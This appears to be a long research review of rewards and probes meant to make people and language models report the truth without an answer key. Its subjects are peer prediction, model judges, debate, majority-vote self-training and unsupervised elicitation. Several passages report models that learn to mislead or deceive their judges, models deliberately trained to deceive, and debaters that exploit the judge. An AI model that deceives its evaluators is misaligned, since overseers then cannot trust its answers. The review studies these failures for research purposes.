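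Two small experiments have tested markets without an outcome, and Lehmann reviews both. Ahlstrom-Vij had online participants trade on the share of black balls in an urn. They saw balls drawn from it and could watch the market price. A market that paid according to its own price at a random closing time was as accurate as one that paid according to the real share. But many participants failed the comprehension check, so they may have thought they were trading in an ordinary market. They also used play money. In an experiment by Slamka and colleagues with 78 people, three markets of this kind were slightly less accurate than an ordinary one and did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions.

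### Token holders who settle disputed bets

Polymarket, a website where people bet real money on future events, uses a version of output agreement to settle disputes about how a market should resolve. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer, and those with more tokens have more votes. The system pays those who vote with the majority and penalises those who vote against it.

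In March 2025, the voters had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. They chose "yes", although the two governments had not yet signed an agreement. Users accused a large token holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket let the result stand and refused refunds.

A single large holder could swing such a vote to the wrong answer. Suppose she controls 30% of the votes, and 60% of the remaining votes go to the correct answer. The correct answer then has 42% of the total, and she can bring the wrong one to 58% by voting for it. She collects the reward for voting with the majority, and can profit again if she has bet on the result. Smaller holders who expect this do best to vote with her, whatever they think of the evidence.

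Token holders may therefore care about the answer as well as the payment, unlike the players in the Halloween game. The vote also differs from peer prediction because it pays for plain agreement and lets one person cast many votes, so it is little guide to how more careful rewards would perform. It does show that an organiser has to limit how much influence each person can buy and find out who gains from a particular answer.

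### A trial that could settle the matter

An experiment with a hidden answer key can show whether a reward makes people more honest or more careful. There is little reason to trust a reward that fails this test on questions nobody can check, and a success carries over to those questions only if people treat them like the ones in the experiment. Recognising a brand name is also much easier than judging a policy, and respondents are less likely to share the same misleading evidence about the brand name.

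A better test would use contested questions whose answers the researchers can keep secret, such as the results of finished but unpublished field trials of employment programmes. The participants could be economists and experienced forecasters with different priors. Lehmann recommends recruiting from forecasting tournaments or universities, because participants in several existing studies did hardly better than chance, which left nothing for a reward to improve.

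The researchers would assign participants at random to five groups:

| Group | Payment | What participants learn about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Flat fee | That the payment is fixed |
| 2 | Peer-based reward | Only that the researchers designed it to encourage honesty |
| 3 | Peer-based reward | The complete rule, with examples |
| 4 | Peer-based reward | Only their scores after each question |
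| 5 | Proper score based on the real answers | That accurate forecasts earn more |

Comparing the second group with the first would measure the effect of the announcement. The third and fourth groups would show whether the reward works without the announcement, and the fifth would show how much an answer key adds. The researchers should pay every participant according to the formula, since paying only the top third, as Weaver and Prelec did in their first experiment, changes the incentives. Some participants in every group should also receive a bonus if the panel reaches a particular conclusion, to imitate an adviser who wants a law to pass.

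The researchers could separate sincerity from accuracy by following Lehmann's suggestion to ask the same question again as a bet on the real answer. A participant who changes her answer was probably not sincere the first time. The trial should also run for many rounds, with and without a summary of other people's answers, since that is how the Halloween players learned to coordinate.

Such a trial would need about 2,400 independent answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect like the one in the coin experiment, where the announcement raised reports of tails from 43% to 47%. Several answers from the same person, or from people who can see each other's reports, would provide less information than the same number of independent answers.

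## Do language models become more truthful without an answer key?

When a question has no answer key, developers still usually train a language model by rewarding answers that a judge prefers, according to *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The judge can be a person, a model trained to imitate people's ratings, or a general language model with grading instructions.

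### Rewarding what a judge prefers

Judges have practical advantages over the methods designed for panels of people. A judge can score a single essay or policy argument without needing a common prior, a batch of similar questions or other respondents. Spotting a bad argument is often easier than writing a good one, so a judge can be useful even if it couldn't have answered the question itself. Developers can also improve a model judge by letting it reason before scoring.

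A judge's error rate can change once its verdict becomes the reward. Suppose a judge wrongly approves 5% of false answers. Training makes approved answers more likely, whether or not they are true. If the false answers that get through have something in common, such as a confident tone or an invented source, the model can learn to write all its answers that way. The judge would then approve more than 5% of the model's false answers, even if it still rejected 95% of the kind the model wrote before training.

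Wen and colleagues showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that models can learn to mislead human judges. The deceptive behaviour emerged from the standard procedure for training on human feedback, as Qiu, Carroll and Allen recount in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026). In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), Cheng and You rewarded models directly for persuasion and found that even small ones became significantly more persuasive, but this result doesn't show whether the models' claims were true.

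Liu and colleagues tested model judges using a more capable model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold standard". They trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train three other models. When the judges gave a score immediately, the trained models kept earning more reward while their gold-standard scores fell. Judges that reasoned first seemed to solve the problem, because the models trained with them got very high gold-standard scores.

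When the researchers read the answers, however, they found that the models had learned a general strategy for deceiving judges, which worked even on a judge not used in training. On a public benchmark for creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred answers from a model with 8 billion parameters to those from Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The researchers had already changed the grading instructions to include a rule against such answers.

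The two kinds of judge had also performed similarly on a fixed set of answers before training began. Developers therefore can't tell from a judge's accuracy on existing answers whether it will work as a reward.

### Two models argue before a judge

Debate is meant to make judging easier. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two equally capable models should defend opposing answers while a judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to find every error alone, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, the debater with the true answer should usually win. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports part of this argument, since models were most persuasive when they defended what they believed. But the same advantage would help a model defend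 a false answer that it believes.

The latest results on debate are mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific developments in front of non-experts, about half of whom started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Hearing a single model argue for one answer did not help. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) finds that debate helps on code and logic tasks if the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers and the judge verifies the critic's claims. A single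 critique provided most of the benefit. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), having the models resolve their disagreement together worked 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, but worse for stronger ones. Carro and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies that used debate for training. In one, debate reduced exploitation of the reward compared with an ordinary model judge. In the other, it improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

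### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Qiu and colleagues replace the judge's verdict with peer prediction. Several models answer the same question, and each is scored on how much its answer reveals about the others' answers. A separate model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely another model's answer is, first without seeing the scored model's answer and then after seeing it. The score for answer Aₛ is

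Σₜ Σⱼ [ln Pⱼ(Aₜ | Aₛ) − ln Pⱼ(Aₜ)]

Here Aₜ is another model's answer and Pⱼ is the probability that expert j assigns to it. The sums run over the other models and the experts. An answer gets a positive score if it makes the other answers easier to predict.

This method resembles that of Miller and colleagues, with the expert doing the ministry's calculations, except that an answer that adds nothing scores zero. If two models had the same signals as the labour reform panel and the expert knew how those signals were related, a model with a "yes" signal would score about 0.04 on average for a sincere answer and −0.04 for a false one.

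Real answers contain paragraphs of reasoning, so nobody could write down the probability of every possible answer in advance. Qiu and colleagues instead show the expert three earlier questions with both models' answers, followed by the new question and the answer to be scored. They then feed in the other model's actual answer and measure the probability the expert assigns to it. The expert doesn't have to know the correct answer, only how one model's answers relate to another's. Qiu and colleagues argue that this favours better-informed models, because someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but people who get it wrong can't predict the correct solution.

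If all the models and experts share a prior, sincere answers form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays any model more. Qiu and colleagues also prove an approximate version for models with different priors, provided that the priors come from the same population and there are enough models and experts. The number required can be large. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer changes the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and priors differ by at most the same factor. To guarantee with 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.1 points by lying, the theorem asks for

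(16 × 2 / 0.1) × ln(2/0.1 + 4/0.05) ≈ 1,500

models and as many experts. The training experiment used four models and one expert, so its results have to stand on their own.

### Repairing a deceptive model

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they had four copies of Llama answer questions and instructed one of them to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters, about one-sixtieth as many as Llama. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the damaged model on 120,000 of these pairs to make the higher-scoring answer more likely.

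This recovered most of the lost accuracy. Using the tiny model to predict answers also worked better than training on a judge's verdicts, whether the judge was the same tiny model or one with 7 billion parameters.

But the same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not been trained to deceive, and a developer would usually want to make that kind of model more truthful. In the deceptive model, the reward restored answers that the model could already give before the researchers trained it to deceive.

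Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. They gave copies of the same model different instructions and compared experts and judges of several sizes. Judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction worked well even when the models were more than 100 times the expert's size.

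Their explanation is that an expert learns little from another model's answer when it can solve the problem without help. A weak expert has to rely on that answer, so an honest answer helps it much more and a deceptive one does more damage. The trend also appeared when they used Wen and colleagues' model, whose deceptive behaviour came from training on human feedback rather than from instructions.

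The size gap does not fully explain the results, however. In a separate comparison, an expert with 360 million parameters scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model above the deceptive copy on 80% of questions. An expert with 7 billion parameters did equally well on a Qwen model with only 1.5 billion. But a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model higher only 44% of the time, which is below chance. A developer would have to test each combination of models on questions with known answers before relying on it.

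### Where the scores stop tracking accuracy

The scores also work much better in some subjects than in others. Qiu and colleagues compared models' average scores with their average accuracy:

| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
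| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The scores were almost unrelated to accuracy in the humanities, and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' priors differ less in STEM subjects. If so, the method is least reliable for contested questions, where priors are likely to differ most.

A larger expert can also make the scores worse. The next table shows how well the scores of individual answers correlated with whether those answers were correct:

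| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Low values are partly unavoidable because the scores vary continuously while an answer is either right or wrong, but that doesn't explain the negative values. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than incorrect ones, while a judge of the same size gave the best results in the table. The models being scored had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, so a developer whose judge is about as capable as the model would do better to use the judge.

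The scores also depend on how many of the models are deceptive. Qiu and colleagues tested four copies of Llama with a 7-billion-parameter expert. A single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still mostly scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. The theorems don't rule out such failures because they only cover the case where one model deceives and the others are honest.

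Qiu and colleagues tested whether the method simply rewards answers that resemble the majority's. They used models from different families and equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and found that small experts still did better. But a misconception that all the models shared could still earn high scores, just as a flawed survey could on the economists' panel.

Every question in these experiments had an answer key, which the researchers kept out of training and used only to measure accuracy. Without the key, they could not have known that the method worked in biology and failed in general knowledge. Exam questions also differ from questions about the labour reform because specialists agree on the answers and the models had probably already learned many of the relevant facts.

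### Models that label each other's answers

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses Kong's determinant method instead, which needs no expert. One model answers a batch of questions, and three others label each answer as correct or incorrect. Each labeller's reward depends only on how its labels relate to those of the other two. After each round, the system adjusts the probabilities each labeller gives to the two labels to increase its reward, without retraining the models. The majority label then guides the model that writes the answers.

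Chen and colleagues tested this with models of about 7 billion parameters. They compared it with four other ways of ranking answers, including one that rewards plain agreement between an answering model and a labeller:

| Test | Accuracy of the best other method | Accuracy with peer elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
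| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The improvement on MMLU apparently came partly from combining the different information that the models contained. Weaker models copying the strongest, which was only 62.7% accurate on its own, would not explain all of it. On GPQA, however, the result is still below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

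The proof that sincere labels earn the highest reward assumes that the models make independent errors. Models that learned from the same websites can make the same mistakes without communicating, though Chen and colleagues consider the assumption natural because the models run separately. The proof that labels become more truthful over time also assumes that the models start close to a truthful strategy and stay there, which rules out all of them swapping "correct" and "incorrect". Chen and colleagues say their method is limited to factual questions.

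### Training a model on its own majority answer

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a simpler approach that uses only one model. The model answers each question several times, and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. This can work because the most common answer is right more often than a single answer.

If a model learned from only one question, this reward would just make it more certain. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the model's most likely answer then approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model says that the labour reform failed in 69% of its attempts. In three attempts, "no" wins the vote with probability

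0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 ≈ 0.77

so training favours "no", until the model gives no other answer. The ministry would then no longer be able to see that the model had doubts.

Training on many questions can work much better than this suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which this kind of training raised the accuracy of a model's majority answers to mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. Many of those answers must have changed from wrong to right, which could not happen if training on each question only reinforced that question's majority answer.

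Wilson and colleagues explain this by how each training update combines the rewards from a large batch of questions. A question's own reward accounts for less than 1% of the change in its answer. Correct labels push the model in a common direction, while the effects of unrelated wrong labels largely cancel out. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions they examined, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of those.

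If a share ε of the rewards is reversed at random, the average update is

(1 − 2ε) × the update from the answer key

When 30% of the labels are reversed at random, the update is only 40% as large but points in the same direction. When the same share was reversed according to a common rule, such as the length of the answer, the update no longer pointed in that direction. The method should therefore fail when people, and the models that learn from them, share a misconception. Wilson and colleagues found that even in mathematics, training with the real answer key led to higher final accuracy than training without it.

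Long training can also undo the gains. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), one general-purpose model improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged towards a single output. A model that gives the same answer to every question always agrees with itself, so it earns the full reward, as in the uninformative equilibrium of output agreement. In the same paper, only models specialised in mathematics benefited from majority voting.

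Whether a model collapses seems to depend on the number of questions. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) cites a systematic study by He and colleagues in which training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Ding attributes this to parameters that affect all of a model's answers, for example by making "no" more likely everywhere. These parameters receive a training signal from every question at once, while those specific to one question receive only that question's share. With more questions, individual answers take longer to settle, so a shared bias has more time to grow.

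In Ding's simplified model, half the questions initially favour "yes" and half "no", and the model answers each three times. Combining the formula with the simulations, collapse begins at about

N = 2.6 / (λ² × ln[0.096 / (p(1 − p)(2p − 1))])

questions. Here p is the initial probability of the favoured answer, and λ measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each answer. If λ is 0.1, the threshold is about 490 questions for p = 0.62 and about 1,500 for p = 0.69. If p is above 0.79, the model never collapses in this way. So the method is safest for questions on which the model is already confident, where there is less to gain from further training.

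Ding also trained a small neural network this way. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. Ding then rewarded variety across answers, which stopped the network from favouring one answer everywhere, but another shared pattern replaced it and accuracy still suffered.

### When the designer knows what models believe about each other

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies peer scoring in theory for models that may have their own preferences. In its example, two models each receive a "high" or "low" signal. Half the time, the situation calls for action and both signals are high. The rest of the time, the situation does not call for action and one randomly chosen model receives a low signal. The designer wants both models to act only when both signals are high, but each model always prefers to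 act.

The designer asks for their signals and tells them what to do. Each model's reward cancels whatever it would gain from its preferred action, makes disobedience infinitely costly and adds a score for the two reports:

| Model's report | Score if the other reports "high" | Score if the other reports "low" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "High" | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| "Low" | 1 | −1 |

When one model's signal is high, the other's is high with probability 2/3. If the other model is truthful, the first model's expected score is 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for lying. When the first model's signal is low, the other's is certain to be high, so the expected score is 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for lying. Telling the truth therefore raises the expected score by 2/9 in both cases. The designer can multiply the scores to outweigh other incentives to lie, because a larger training reward doesn't cost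 any money.

The models don't need a common prior, but the designer has to know what a model would believe about the other model after receiving each possible signal. Bergemann and colleagues point out that Qiu and colleagues avoid this requirement by having an expert estimate the probabilities.

The example also has an untruthful equilibrium, in which the first model always reports "low" and the second always reports "high". If either model changed its report alone, its payoff would drop, from 1 to 7/9 for the first and from 1/9 to −1 for the second. In this equilibrium the models never act, which is wrong half the time. Bergemann and colleagues present the example as a theoretical benchmark and did not test it on language models.

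### A test with hidden answers

A decisive experiment would start with an ordinary model instead of one that researchers had trained to deceive. It would use recent research findings that were published after the models' training data ends, including some on contested policies. The researchers would sort the questions into two groups, according to whether most models initially give the right answer or the same wrong one. They would then train copies of the model with different rewards:

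| Reward | What the comparison would show |
| --- | --- |
| None | How much answers change by chance |
| A judge's preference | Whether the usual method improves accuracy or only persuasion |
| A judge's verdict after a debate | Whether an opponent makes the judge harder to fool |
| Peer prediction | Whether predicting other answers favours true ones |
| The model's own majority answer | Whether comparing different models adds anything |
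| The answer key | How much improvement is possible |

All the rewards should use the same training questions, and the researchers should measure accuracy on new questions from both groups. If a reward favours truth, accuracy should rise even on questions where most models share a mistake. If it only favours agreement, accuracy should stay low or fall on those questions, though it may rise on the others. The control group is needed because some wrong majority answers will become right by chance when a model answers again.

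The researchers should also ask each question in neutral terms and again with a reason to lie, as Ren and colleagues did, to learn whether a reward changes the model's beliefs or only its statements. For peer prediction, they should vary the size of the expert and the share of deceptive models. They should train for well over 500 steps on more than 512 questions, because shorter or smaller runs could miss the collapse that other researchers have observed.

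## Does truthfulness carry over from questions that can be checked?

Nobody can check whether the ministry's labour reform worked, but researchers have measured the effects of other reforms that governments introduced in randomly chosen regions. A developer could train a model to answer questions about those reforms truthfully and hope that it will be just as truthful about the ministry's. A second approach, unsupervised elicitation, works without an answer key by looking for answers that are consistent with one another, on the assumption that true answers will be.

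Both approaches avoid having to reward an answer to the open question. A model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so training it on some questions also affects its answers to others. Models also learn a great deal from predicting text before anyone rewards them. If a model already represents whether a statement is true, the developer only has to get it to report this, and doesn't need to know the answer. But other things the model has learned, such as what experts tend to say, may match the correct answers to the checkable questions just as well.

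### Training on easier questions

Researchers call the first approach easy-to-hard generalization. Many of the experiments use a probe, a small formula that turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while reading a text) into a single score. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which probes trained on simple statements also worked on harder multiple-choice questions. Calibration can carry over too. The Brier-score training by Damani and colleagues roughly halved calibration error on datasets the model had not trained on, although these datasets, like the multiple-choice questions, had answer keys.

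People write the answer keys, and their mistakes matter more as the questions get harder. Suppose a developer trains a model on questions about 1,000 reforms, and the evaluators who wrote the key were wrong about 20 of them. A model that always tells the truth would match the key 980 times, while one that predicts the evaluators' conclusions would match it 1,000 times, so training would favour the second model. The two models would agree on 98% of these reforms, but they could disagree much more often about reforms that evaluators find difficult.

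### Searching for truth inside a model

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labelled answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", they write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the model's activations for both. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word a text ends with. Finally, they train a probe to give each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the probe's penalty is

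[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. With that term alone, the probe could output 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises the probe unless one of the probabilities is zero.

Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with the correct labels. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, so it had learned something not specific to reviews.

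They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which lowered the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy did not fall, so it might have detected knowledge that the model's answers did not reflect. But starting the prompt with correctly answered questions affected models in a similar way, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop rather than the false answers in it.

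The method does not show which of the probe's two groups of answers means "yes". Peer prediction has the same problem when all the panellists swap "yes" and "no". Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. This requires an answer key, although they describe a way to do without one in principle.

This penalty also discourages panellists from reporting doubt, unlike a Brier penalty based on real outcomes. If a panellist with a "yes" signal reported her real belief of 31%, the second term would penalise her by 0.31², or about 0.096. She could avoid any penalty by claiming to be certain of either answer.

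### Why consistency does not single out truth

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let h be 1 if a reform's name starts with a letter in the first half of the alphabet, and 0 otherwise. A probe could report p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its penalty would be

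[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because h is always either 0 or 1. The probe gets a perfect score without containing any information about whether reforms work, just as panellists could earn the full reward by agreeing on the same letter rule.

Real probes rarely give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem about a slightly corrected version of the penalty that treats 0 and 1 alike. For any probe and any set of questions, we can replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on those questions. The expression in square brackets changes from p⁺ + p⁻ − 1 to 1 − p⁺ − p⁻, which has the same square, and the corrected second term stays the same too. The new probe therefore has the same penalty but gives the opposite answer to every question in the set. With the right choice of set, we can produce any pattern of answers without changing the penalty.

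These theorems show that bad probes can score well, but not that training will produce them. To test whether it does, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They randomly added "Banana" to half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes from contrast-consistent search instead detected the added word with 100% accuracy.

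In a more realistic experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, whom it described as an expert. Her opinions were random, but the probes predicted them instead of the content of the reviews. (Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the text.)

In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice avoided the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't state her opinion about the final question. Nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent search gave Alice's wrong answer for texts about companies, while mostly classifying other texts correctly. Simpler unsupervised methods were less affected. A model trained to follow instructions was also more resistant, and its probes followed Alice's opinion only after she had repeated it several times.

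Adding more consistency conditions may not solve the problem. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. For example, a model could represent both whether the reform worked and whether the minister's supporters think it worked, and either feature could pass every consistency test. Burns has suggested that there would be few such features, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because models can represent many features and people's beliefs help predict what they write.

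### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add another condition. Their method, internal coherence maximization, looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score for a set of labels is

α × Σᵢ ln P(label i | all the other labels) − number of contradictions

where P is the probability that the model gives to a label after reading the other questions and their labels, and α is a weight. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is −10.5. If it gives each a probability of 0.6, the sum is −51.1. The second part of the formula penalises contradictions, for example when two different answers to the same mathematics problem are both labelled "true". Without it, labelling everything "true" could score well, because every label would be easy to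 predict.

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It starts with a few random labels, typically eight.
2. It picks a question and gives it the label that the model considers most likely given the existing ones.
3. It resolves any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the best score.
4. It keeps the changes if they improve the overall score. Otherwise it usually discards them, and does so more often as the search goes on.

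The search can revisit questions it has already labelled, so it can correct early mistakes. Even when Wen and colleagues deliberately made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

They then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on labels from people or answer keys:

| Test | Internal coherence maximization | Answer key or human labels | Contrast-consistent search |
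| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (answer key) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (questions about common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% (answer key) | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% (answer key) | Not tested |

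On the blog posts, people were right only about 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that the model could not have learned from their labels. The result for common misconceptions is also encouraging, because repeating popular beliefs would have scored badly. However, many texts explain why those beliefs are wrong, so the model may only have had to recognise which of two familiar answers was the correction. No such correction exists for the labour reform.

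The method fails if the model doesn't connect the task with the right concept. Wen and colleagues imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but they asked the model only which of two poems was better, so it had no reason to associate the question with the sun. The method did no better than guessing, even though labels based on the word "sun" would have been perfectly consistent.

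They also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of responses according to which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and they used these labels to train a judge that supplied the rewards. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with high-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. Another model assigned these scores, so they are weak evidence about truthfulness.

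Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why such methods work in their paper *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the probability a model gives to a whole set of answers taken together, and internal coherence maximization optimises a closely related quantity. In their theory, the information that seems to be missing comes from the text the model learned from. They prove a guarantee on accuracy that is strongest when the model's expectations closely match the process that generates the right answers. The proof covers training that also uses some correct labels, and they offer only a conjecture about training with none.

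If the theory is right, consistency can bring out what a model has learned, but it can't correct an error that is common throughout its training text, such as a bias in most writing about labour reforms.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested both approaches on datasets with another feature that the model might detect more easily than truth. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained to follow instructions, and it had to judge each statement without first writing out any reasoning.

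Canavan and colleagues compared several methods. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger. Adding other simple datasets made little difference in early trials. The unsupervised methods included contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. They also included bootstrapped prompting, in which the model labels some questions, then repeatedly relabels them using its previous labels as examples. Canavan and colleagues chose bootstrapped prompting over internal coherence maximization because earlier work had found that it was similarly accurate and took much less compute.

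| What the model had to judge | Competing feature | Result for most methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two solutions to a mathematics problem is correct | A professor's answer, which agrees with one solution at random | Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| The same | Extra punctuation in one solution | Accuracy changed by less than 5 points |
| The same | Past or future tense in one solution | Accuracy changed by less than 2 points |
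| Whether a political statement is factually correct | Whether the statement is left-wing | Answers matched political leaning better than the facts |
| Whether an online comment is sexually explicit | Whether the comment is toxic | Answers matched toxicity about as well or better |

Giving some weight to a professor's opinion is usually sensible, so the first result does not by itself show that the methods ignored truth. The political statements are stronger evidence. They came from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, and the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct. The answers followed political leaning, even though leaning was unrelated to accuracy in this dataset. A small model may not know many of the facts, but ignorance alone would produce errors unrelated to politics.

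This is a serious problem for the labour reform, since many people's views on such reforms depend on their politics. A probe could separate claims the left tends to accept from those the right tends to accept, and its answers would still look orderly and confident.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they combined up to 256 probes, hoping that at least some would detect truth. They weighted the probes either by whether they agreed with the others or by how well they did on the number comparisons. Second, they mixed the two approaches, for example by training one probe on both the number comparisons and the consistency penalty from contrast-consistent search.

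Neither remedy was reliable. Combining probes using principal components was the only method whose answers did not match political leaning more closely than they matched the facts, but it failed on the online comments. If most probes detect the same prominent feature, weighting them by agreement gives that feature more influence.

### Confidence about political claims

The other test checked whether the methods could recognise questions that have no objective answer. Using the larger Llama 3.1 70B, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with claims about what governments ought to do, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect solutions very low and political claims in the middle.

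To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in scores came from mathematics. Let G be the mathematics scores and P the political scores, with averages μ_G and μ_P. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the measure is

½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²]

Suppose a method gives correct arithmetic solutions a score of +1 and incorrect ones −1, and there are equal numbers of each. If every political claim scores 0, the measure is 1. If half of the political claims score +1 and half −1, the measure drops to 0.5, because the scores for political claims are then as far from 0 as those for arithmetic.

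Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6. If the two averages are equal, a score of 0.6 means that the political scores are still about 82% as spread out as the mathematics scores. Yet some methods ranked a correct mathematics solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. Good performance on checkable questions therefore did not ensure that a method's scores showed uncertainty when they should have.

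In a blog post about the experiments, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues explain that the methods failed in different ways. Some, including contrast-consistent search, learned to separate mathematics from politics instead of truth from falsehood. Contrast-consistent search can make this mistake because whether a question is about politics is another feature that can satisfy its conditions. Bootstrapped prompting ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct. Its labels could only be "true" or "false", so the model could not label a claim as neither, and each round gave it more one-sided examples to follow.

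Combining probes or mixing the two approaches did not solve this problem either. But a probe trained with the correct labels, and with a target of 0.5 for political claims, did well, so the model's activations contained enough information to tell the two kinds of question apart. The other methods did not reward using that information. Training this probe also required someone to decide which claims should get a target of 0.5, and people may disagree about that too on contested questions.

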